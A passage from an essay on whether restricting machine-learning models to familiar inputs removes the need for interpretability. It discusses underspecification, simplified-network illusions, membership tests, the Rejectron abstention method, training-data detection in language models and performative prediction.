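The models f = x₁ and f = x₂ use entirely different features but give the same output on every real case. A query at (1, 0) would distinguish them, because one model outputs 1 and the other 0. Off-data queries can distort a measure of importance on real data and still be the best way to find out which feature a model uses. The lender with one model based on employment and another based on home ownership could likewise tell them apart by entering an invented long-term employee who rents.

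D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that training procedures are often underspecified, meaning that they can return many models that predict equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models may behave very differently elsewhere.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of T days. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/T, so early case counts determine this difference but not either β or T individually. A model with β = 0.3 and T = 10 has a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.4 and T = 5. Both fit the early data, but the first implies that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 15%. Doctors could find out which explanation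 is right by observing how long patients stay infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

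Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that favour the wrong mechanism. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they think are cancerous, so the most accurate model on their photographs has to use the ink. In an underspecified problem, a model with the right mechanism would score as well as the others, but nothing in the training procedure selects it. An explanation of one such model may therefore describe behaviour that resulted only from its random seed. Unlike the two-feature models, real networks sometimes disagree even on familiar cases. On average, a pair of the 50 classifiers gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images. A system could treat such disagreement as a reason to abstain.

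### Simplified networks that match only on familiar data

Researchers with full access to a neural network can examine its internal values, but there are usually too many to follow, so they often simplify the network and interpret the simplified version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such versions still behave like the original on new kinds of input.

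They trained small Transformers on strings of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. It does this with attention, which compares lists of numbers for different positions to determine which earlier positions to use. The researchers shortened these lists, keeping only the directions along which the lists varied most across 1,000 training strings.

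The simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, even with as few as four numbers per list. On strings with new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions, so anyone who relied on it would have underestimated how well the original handled those strings.

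A different simplification made the network attend to only one earlier position at a time. The simplified network matched the original even on new patterns. But on strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified network did slightly better, so it would have made the original look more reliable than it was.

Similar gaps appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head at a time produced networks that agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The largest gap came from a head that seemed to copy names from earlier in the code. On repeated words, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% for Java and to as low as 61% for the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java produced no clear gap, so simplifications don't fail under every shift in domain.

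The four-number version is still a good description of what the network does with familiar strings. It fails elsewhere partly because the researchers kept what varied most in the training data, and something that varies little there may matter a great deal for new strings. Adding new kinds of string to the sample might help, but the researchers would have to know in advance which kinds to add.

### Using familiar data to predict unfamiliar behaviour

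Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether a network's internal values on familiar inputs indicate how it will behave on unfamiliar ones. They trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing as opening brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like "(())", or neither, like "(()))".

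The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings that satisfied only the counting rule, such as "())(". The networks differed in number of layers, training settings and random seeds, but all had been at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule on every string, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 classified strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have been using this shortcut on the familiar strings, where it would have given many wrong answers.

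Next, the researchers looked for attention heads that, on familiar strings, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule on those strings had no such head.

On randomly chosen held-out networks, the sign had an AUC of 0.85. Predictions based only on the number of layers and the training settings had an AUC of 0.95, so looking inside the networks was unnecessary in that case. But when the researchers held out every network with a particular combination of layers and settings, the AUC of those predictions fell to 0.54, close to chance, while predictions based on the heads still had an AUC of 0.73. In a second experiment, with 79 networks that turned English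 statements into questions, a similar sign had an AUC of 0.76.

The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When the researchers made every head spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, but networks with another type followed it more often, so heads of the second type had been making the networks break the rule. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

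Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist because they want an interpretation to predict what a network will do, whether or not it identifies the mechanism. But they knew which two rules to look for and had new strings on which those rules give different results. A lender that can describe an unfamiliar applicant can run its model on that description to get the prediction. Signs inside the network of how it will behave would be most useful for applicants nobody has thought of, and this experiment does not show that they work in those cases.

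### Testing explanations under controlled shifts

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, want researchers to treat interpretations as scientific hypotheses. An interpretation that describes a real mechanism should predict a model's behaviour under a controlled shift, where the mechanism still applies but the shortcuts that usually accompany it do not. They note that two popular interpretation methods give plausible results even for untrained networks with random weights. An interpretation that seems plausible on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that anyone has understood the model.

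The lender's invented applicants, who have long-term jobs but rent their homes, are an example of a controlled shift. If the model relies on employment rather than homeownership, its predictions for them should match its predictions for homeowners with the same jobs. The lender can run this test without knowing whether such people repay their loans, because the explanation describes the model rather than borrowers.

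An explanation can fail a test outside its domain and still be accurate within it. In the bracket experiment, a quarter of the heads of one type consistently attended to the opposite kind of position from the one expected on new strings, although the description of those heads was accurate on familiar strings. A lender that never leaves the domain can still use such an explanation there. The failure matters more if the lender had planned to use the explanation as a reason to extend the model to new applicants.

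*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends that researchers specify exactly what quantity an interpretation describes. This would help readers avoid confusing the claim that a four-number version gives the same answers on familiar strings with the claim that the network uses only four numbers to match brackets. A held-out sample of familiar strings can confirm the first claim, which is about outputs, but the new strings are evidence against the second, which is about the mechanism.

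### Simpler explanations for narrower domains

A narrow domain can also make a model easier to explain. Suppose a model outputs x². Over an interval of width w, the best straight line differs from the model's output by at most w²/8. This maximum error is 12.5 over the interval from 0 to 10, but 0.125 over an interval of width 1. A straight line can therefore be too inaccurate to explain the model over the whole range, but accurate enough for a user who needs only a small part of it.

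The same reasoning may apply to sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time, so that a person can try to interpret each one. An autoencoder has a fixed number of features, so one trained on general text has to divide them among cooking, law, football and every other subject. If it were trained only on medical text, it could use them all for medical distinctions, and so should describe the network's activity on medical text in more detail. A hospital that uses a language model only on clinical notes would not need the features for football.

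The resulting features may not suit other text, though. Li and colleagues cite evidence that the features an autoencoder finds depend heavily on its training data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a controlled test with a small network and an autoencoder trained on the network's activity for familiar inputs. As the researchers gradually shifted the input distribution, the explanation became steadily less faithful. A version that adapted to the shift stayed close to the network throughout.

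As the fixed autoencoder became less faithful, its reconstruction error (the difference between the network's activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction of it) also rose. The hospital could measure this error on new notes without knowing the patients' outcomes. If larger networks behave the same way, a rising error would be a sign that the hospital's explanation no longer fits the notes, even if the language model's predictions were still accurate.

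## Whether restriction removes the need for interpretability or moves it

A lender that confines its model to familiar applicants may decide that it needs no explanation of the model at all, not even one that holds only for those applicants. Its argument would run as follows:

1. People inspect a model's workings only because they cannot otherwise tell where it will fail.
2. Inside the model's domain, the user knows how often it fails.
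3. The user can tell whether a new input is inside the domain.
4. The user will apply the model only inside the domain.

So nobody needs to inspect the model.

Hausman's car buyer looks under the hood because a road test shows little about how the car will perform later. Premises 2 to 4 describe conditions under which the buyer would no longer have that reason to look. The argument depends on whether anyone can meet those conditions without knowing how the model works.

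### Contesting, repairing and learning

People also inspect models to contest decisions, repair faults and learn about the world. A rejected applicant who hears that the model is right 97% of the time has nothing specific to dispute. An engineer who sees the error rate rise from 3% to 6% does not know what to change. In *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, Malik (2020) argues that models built for prediction are unreliable for gaining insight into the underlying system, and a low error rate does not change that.

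A defender of restriction can reply that deciding whether to rely on a prediction and explaining it to an applicant are separate tasks, and limit premise 1 to the first. That seems fair, since an applicant's right to a reason does not show that the lender is wrong to trust the score. But the narrower premise supports only the conclusion that the lender does not have to inspect the model to rely on it. The lender may still have to inspect it to give the applicant a reason.

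### What a known error rate covers

A model with a 3% error rate makes about 30 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, but the rate doesn't show which decisions are wrong. Inspecting the model often wouldn't show this either, because one borrower may repay a loan while another with an identical file defaults.

A black box can also come with a measure of uncertainty for each case. Conformal prediction, for example, returns a set of possible outcomes large enough to include the true one in a chosen share of cases, say 95%. If the set for an applicant contains both "repay" and "default", the lender can pass the case to a loan officer. But Dunn and Beltran point out that the 95% is an average over repeated draws, so the share could be much lower in a group with little data.

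They also distinguish between a model's error on cases with recorded outcomes, its error on all the cases people once considered, and its error in the intended use. Suppose a lender used to refuse 40% of applicants, and its model is wrong about 3% of those who got loans but would have been wrong about 25% of those who didn't. Its error on all past applicants would then be 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 25% = 11.8%. The lender can measure only the 3%, because it has no outcomes for the people it refused and reweighting its files can't supply them.

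Even a correct error rate applies only to cases that arrive in the same way as the test cases. In *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues trained a neural network to read eight lower-case letters, and it misread 1.3% of the test letters. To simulate an attack, they took one misread example of each letter, made 3,000 copies with a single pixel slightly altered, and mixed the copies with an equal number of ordinary letters. Each copy looked ordinary, but a model with an error rate of about 1% on test letters could misread nearly half of such a batch. Fraudsters who found one profile that the lender's model wrongly approved could likewise submit many near-copies of it. Errors can also multiply without an attack, when a new disease produces many lung scans that each look normal.

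The defender can say that such a batch does not come from the model's domain. If so, the user needs a way to recognise such batches, and premise 3 is the claim that the user has one.

### The membership test as another model

Nobody can tell from a single input which distribution it came from. Identical applications describing a 40-year-old with a steady salary could come from one of the lender's usual customers, someone responding to a new advertising campaign, or a fraudster copying an earlier application. In the letter experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues also tried SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't use the new batch as a whole. It worked very well when the unfamiliar inputs were capital letters but failed on the copied letters.

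The same applicant also belongs to many groups with different error rates. Suppose the model is wrong for 2% of salaried applicants and 12% of applicants from a certain mining town. A salaried applicant from the town belongs to both groups, and the lender may have tested the model on too few such people to know their error rate. Knowing that the applicant falls within the domain does not tell the lender which rate to use.

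A membership test is a predictive model, because it takes an input and estimates whether the main model will be accurate on that input. Its user needs to know where it fails. If the test is opaque, the reasoning behind premise 1 gives the user a reason to inspect it. The user could instead restrict the test to its own domain, but that would require another membership test.

A good track record for the test can end this regress, as it can for explanation methods, but only for the kinds of unfamiliar applicant the lender has tried the test on. For other kinds, it matters whether a person can understand how the test works.

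Suppose a chemist has two membership tests for a model that predicts toxicity. One accepts a compound if its molecular weight is between 150 and 500, it has at most four rings and it contains no metal. The other runs the compound through the network and accepts it if its hidden-layer activity is close to that of a training compound. The hidden-layer test may well work better, since it can respond to patterns that nobody thought to list.

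A colleague then proposes a compound with a reactive group that no training compound had. The chemist can see at once that the three-limit test ignores reactive groups, so it may accept the compound. The chemist has to run the hidden-layer test to find out whether it accepts the compound, and acceptance would be hard to interpret. The activity might look familiar because the group doesn't affect toxicity, or because training never required the network to respond to it, as with the network that could barely separate dogs from cats.

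A readable test can still be inaccurate, but the chemist can foresee some of its mistakes. Three limits are also much easier to check than a network's weights. The chemist still has to know that reactive groups matter, which is knowledge of chemistry, not of the model.

Some domains have no explicit boundary. Dunn and Beltran want to reconstruct which regions of chemistry companies used to avoid. Where chemists followed a written rule, the rule defines the region. Where chemists relied on judgement, Dunn and Beltran propose building a classifier to imitate that judgement, reporting how often it is wrong in each direction, and accounting for those errors in later estimates. This approach treats the domain's boundary as an uncertain prediction.

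### How much an imperfect test helps

A test can be useful without being reliable. Suppose one accepts 95% of inputs inside the domain and 10% of those outside, and that the model is wrong about 3% of inside inputs and 40% of outside ones. If 5% of all inputs are outside, the accepted cases consist of 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of all inputs from inside and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% from outside. The error rate on accepted cases is

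(0.9025 × 0.03 + 0.005 × 0.40) / 0.9075 ≈ 3.2%.

The same calculation with 30% of inputs outside gives the second row:

| Inputs outside the domain | Error with no test | Error on accepted cases | Cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 14.1% | 4.6% | 30.5% |

When many inputs are unfamiliar, the test cuts the error rate by about two-thirds, and nobody has to understand the test or the model. But people have to deal with the refused cases. When only 5% of inputs are outside the domain, just over half of the refused cases are inside it, and the model would have got nearly all of those right.

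The lender can use held-out files to estimate how many familiar applicants pass the test (95%) and how often the model is wrong about those who pass (3%). The corresponding figures for unfamiliar applicants, 10% and 40%, depend on who those applicants turn out to be. Suppose 30% of applicants are unfamiliar. If half of them pass instead of a tenth, the model's error rate across everyone who passes is 9.8%. If only a tenth pass but the model is wrong about 80% of those, the error rate is 6.3%.

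The lender can get some warning from the refusal rate, which rises when more applicants fall outside the domain. With the original figures, it equals 5% plus 0.85 times the share of applicants outside, so a rise from 9% to 30% would alert the lender long before anyone defaulted. But if the test passed unfamiliar applicants as often as familiar ones, the refusal rate would stay at 5% however many applied, and the lender would get no warning.

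### Abstention with a guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues developed a method that does not require any guess about where the unfamiliar inputs come from. Their algorithm, Rejectron, uses labelled training examples, a batch of new inputs without labels, and a class C of candidate rules, such as all linear rules on ten features. It has four steps:

1. Choose a rule h from C that fits the training data.
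2. Search C for a rule that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Refuse every input on which the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs until no rule that fits the training data disagrees with h on more than a small share of the batch.

Suppose C contains one rule based on employment and another based on home ownership, and the two agree on every past applicant. If enough long-term employees who rent appear among the new applicants, Rejectron will abstain from classifying them. The lender does not need to know which rule is right or even that both exist. Rejectron searches for such disagreements, while training several networks from different random seeds can reveal them only if the networks happen to differ.

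The method works because the true rule, if it is in C, also fits the training data. If h were still wrong on many of the accepted inputs, the search could have picked the true rule and found the disagreement. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

With n training examples and n new inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the new inputs come from. Rejectron refuses at most a share ε* of inputs from the training distribution, and it accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε* of inputs from the new one, where

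ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension of C, the largest number of points that the rules in C can label in every possible way. For linear rules on ten features, d is 11. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.05, ε* is about 0.30, so the lender could be sure only that accepted mistakes make up at most 60% of new applicants. With a million of each, ε* is 0.036, and the limits are 3.6% for refusals of familiar applicants and 7.2% for accepted mistakes. Actual results may be much better than these worst-case limits. Still, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can make the limit shrink faster than √(d/n), whereas ordinary learning without shift achieves roughly d/n.

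This guarantee limits mistakes as a share of all new inputs, including refused ones. If Rejectron refuses 90% of new applicants and misclassifies another 5%, it is wrong about half of the applicants it classifies. The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on refusals of new inputs, so Rejectron may refuse all the new applicants if they are entirely unlike the old ones.

The guarantee also requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same, so it would not hold in a recession in which the same kinds of applicant default more often. Noise also weakens the guarantee. If even the best rule in C is wrong about a share η of cases in both settings, no method can guarantee that the rates of mistakes and refusals are both below √(η/8), which is about 6% for η = 3%.

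The most important condition is that C contains the true rule. Suppose the true rule depends on steady work, but C contains only rules based on home ownership. No candidate would then reliably disagree with h where h is wrong, and Rejectron could accept renters and misjudge them. If C contained every possible rule, some candidate would disagree with h about any applicant not in the files, and the method would have no basis for accepting new kinds of applicant. Choosing C therefore requires an assumption about borrowers.

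Rejectron also relies on a procedure for finding the best-fitting rule in C, which can take impossibly long even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives faster methods that work by accepting or rejecting a whole batch of inputs at once. One of them compares averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the new inputs with those of the training inputs, and rejects the batch if they differ too much. If it accepts, the classifier's error on the batch is provably low. These methods assume that the training inputs follow a specific type of distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction. For some classes, certifying a batch also takes far longer than learning the rule. For example, when the rules use d yes-or-no features and switching a feature on never turns a "yes" into a "no", learning time grows roughly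 like 2^√d, but certification time grows like 2^d.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the assumption about training inputs is hard to avoid. Without it, a fast method for rejecting batches would also give a fast method for rejecting single inputs. Even for linear rules, either method would solve a problem that the paper describes as long open and a standard barrier in the field. The paper gets around this barrier by letting the learner request the correct labels for inputs it chooses. A physicist with a simulator can supply these labels, but a lender cannot find out whether an invented applicant would have repaid.

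Some models make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next input. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) describes a learner for this setting. It imitates an expert and stops as soon as any of a small set of other policies that also fit the expert's recorded actions would act differently. In the paper's example, a car trained on dry, sunny roads pulls over in a blizzard. The paper's guarantee covers only what happens up to the moment of stopping, so it does not rule out stopping in a dangerous place.

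These results are the best answer to the regress of membership tests. Nobody has to read h or the rules that disagree with it, and the guarantee covers untested kinds of unfamiliar input. But the user has to be right about C and about how stable the relation between inputs and outcomes is. Inspecting a network would not establish either, because both are claims about the world.

### Language models without a known domain

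*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) notes that the training data of many frontier models remain undisclosed. This makes Premise 3 especially hard to satisfy for general-purpose language models.

A user without access to a model's training data might try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was in that data. Training lowers a language model's loss on its training text, so text from the training data should have a lower loss. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested this on OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers published the training data. An index of the data gave the exact number of copies of any sentence.

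For ordinary sentences from six novels, the loss of a small OLMo-2 model distinguished sentences in the training data from those outside it with an AUC of only 0.60. Most of the comparison sentences were the originals with one word changed. Among these ordinary sentences, more copies in the training data did not raise the AUC, which was 0.66 for sentences with one to nine copies and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. The AUC reached 0.83 for twelve famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but these lines may have been easy to predict for reasons connected with their fame. Replacing the comparison sentences with prose in a different style raised the AUC to 0.94 for the same famous lines.

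To control for differences between sentences, Nik Khah then compared the two families' losses on the same 747 sentences. Differences in the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation in the difference in loss. Low loss is therefore a poor sign that a particular text was in a model's training data, since the text may simply be easy to predict. These results concern exact sentences, though, and a text can resemble the training data without appearing in it.

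When the training data are public, researchers can measure resemblance directly, but only roughly. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) used two neural networks that turn text into lists of numbers to compare prompts with 10,000 random documents from each of three training corpora. Even sentences from the same corpora had an average similarity of only 0.49 to 0.61 to their nearest sampled document, where 1 is the maximum. The score depended on the network, and a sample of 10,000 leaves out nearly all of the corpus. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which used similarity to select training data, found it infeasible to compare every training document with every benchmark question and trained a classifier to predict the similarity instead. Using this technique to restrict a language model would mean relying on a second trained model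 to decide which inputs the first can be trusted on.

Developers often train an existing model further on their own data, and they may not know what data it was originally trained on. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), on models for making decisions, compares evaluation questions with the developers' own training questions. The evaluation questions were clearly less familiar, with a median similarity to the nearest training question of 0.24, against 0.56 for held-out training questions. But the developers could not rule out overlap between the evaluation questions and the data used to train the underlying models.

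Outsiders cannot check whether an example falls outside a closed model's training distribution. *OODBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle images and text, therefore checks whether a closed model's performance on its examples drops in the same way as that of open models. This is reasonable evidence about a benchmark, but a user who wants to abstain on unfamiliar inputs needs to identify them before seeing the model's errors.

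Researchers who need a clear boundary often build small models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typing errors, so text with such errors is outside its domain. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses models with up to 2.2 billion parameters, all trained on one public collection of text, so that researchers can sort questions by whether the collection supports an answer. Premise 3 is close to true for these models because the researchers chose the data to make it so.

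A defender of restriction can reply that the user doesn't need the training data. A hospital could define a domain by its own purpose, such as summarising discharge letters from its wards, and use the model for nothing else. Doctors would check a random sample of the summaries. This is closer to Friedman's idea of finding a theory's scope from its errors than to measuring resemblance to the training data, and it works even if the supplier keeps that data secret. The hospital would have to repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model or the wards changed their letters. This approach is of little use to people who can't list their questions in advance and want a general-purpose assistant for that reason.

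### When the model's use changes its domain

Premise 4 is partly a prediction about how people will behave. A lender whose test excludes 30% of applicants from the model has to pay loan officers to handle them, so it has a reason to loosen the test.

An interpretable model offers some protection if it receives an input outside its restricted domain. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, look for the input on which a model differs most from a trusted reference model. They search all the inputs the model might receive, including improbable ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. If the model is a decision tree with 20 endpoints and the reference is a tree with 10, at most 200 pairs of endpoints can overlap, so a computer can check every pair and find the largest difference exactly. For a general black box, the computer has to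 try inputs one after another, with a much weaker guarantee of finding the largest difference. A large difference is not necessarily a mistake, but the user can examine the inputs that produce it before anyone applies the model to them.

Even a user who never loosens the test can leave the domain, because acting on predictions can change the outcomes. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible with theory and statistics alone, since an authoritative forecast would alter the behaviour it predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review how machine learning researchers now study such effects. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Drivers switch to a road when a navigation service predicts light traffic there, which makes the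 prediction fail.

In this theory, the data depend on the model in use. Using a model with parameters θ produces a data distribution D(θ), and the risk that matters is Risk(θ, D(θ)). A held-out test measures Risk(θ, D(φ)), where φ stands for the parameters of the model in use when the lender collected the data. The two risks can differ even if the test was perfect.

Credit is one of the examples in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022). A bank's prediction about a client affects the interest rate, which affects the client's finances. Suppose that 3% of a group of borrowers would default at the basic interest rate. The lender charges more when it predicts more risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate:

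actual rate = 3 + 0.5 × predicted rate.

A model trained on old data predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, and 4.5% do. After retraining it predicts 4.5%, and 5.25% default. With further retraining the prediction approaches 6%, where the predicted and actual rates match. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a model at this point performatively stable and compare the situation to an echo chamber, because the data that result from its predictions never contradict them. The applicants' details need not have changed, so a membership test that checks only inputs would accept them throughout. The lender would see that the model is accurate but not that its own pricing causes half of the defaults.

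This example contradicts Morgenstern's pessimism about accuracy but supports the worry that accurate predictions can be undesirable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence the outcomes, and that such predictions are often undesirable.

The inputs can change as well. Applicants may adjust their answers to get a better score, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats as another form of the same phenomenon. Dunn and Beltran describe a version in drug discovery, where a program designing molecules to score well on a safety model may raise the scores without making the molecules safer.

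### Accurate predictions that do harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

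To see how this affects the model's accuracy, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive for six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive that long with treatment and 20 without. The model predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours will survive and those with fast-growing tumours will die.

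| | Before the model's use | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Model's error rate | 40% | 30% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's recorded accuracy improves. A membership test on the inputs would not detect the change, since the hospital sees the same mixture of tumours as before. Conversely, if doctors use a model to identify people at risk of heart attacks and then prevent the attacks, its predictions will look less accurate.

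In the cancer example, a calibration check would detect the change, because the model would still predict 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model that changes who gets treatment can stay calibrated once in use only if treatment makes no difference for the patients whose treatment changed. Poor calibration therefore doesn't show whether the model helped or harmed patients. Retraining the cancer model would hide the problem, because it would then predict 20%.

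Inspecting the model would not have prevented this harm. Its rule, that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, is simple and true, but the doctors needed to know how different tumours respond to radiotherapy.

Defenders of restriction have a good reply in the trial that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, which gives some doctors access to the model at random and compares how patients fare. The trial treats the model as a black box and measures the effect of using it, which matters more than the model's error rate. The result applies only to hospitals and treatments like those in the trial, so anyone relying on it elsewhere would have to define a new domain.

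### What each objection leaves standing

Even if people want reasons, premise 1 still holds for a user who only has to act on predictions and doesn't have to explain them to anyone. Despite the objection about error rates, the average error rate still applies to cases drawn the same way as the test cases, but it gives no assurance about one person, a small group or a batch chosen to exploit the model's mistakes.

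Because each membership test needs another test to check it, users can rely on one only to screen out the kinds of unfamiliar input they have tried it on. To screen out other kinds, they can use a test whose workings they can read, or accept the refusals and assumptions of a method like Rejectron. If a language model's training data is undisclosed, they can still measure its errors on a narrow task.

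Performative effects do not undermine premise 4 if predictions do not influence what they predict, such as when an astronomer classifies galaxies. In other cases, the user can run a trial to measure the effects of acting on the model, but has to repeat it when those effects may have changed.
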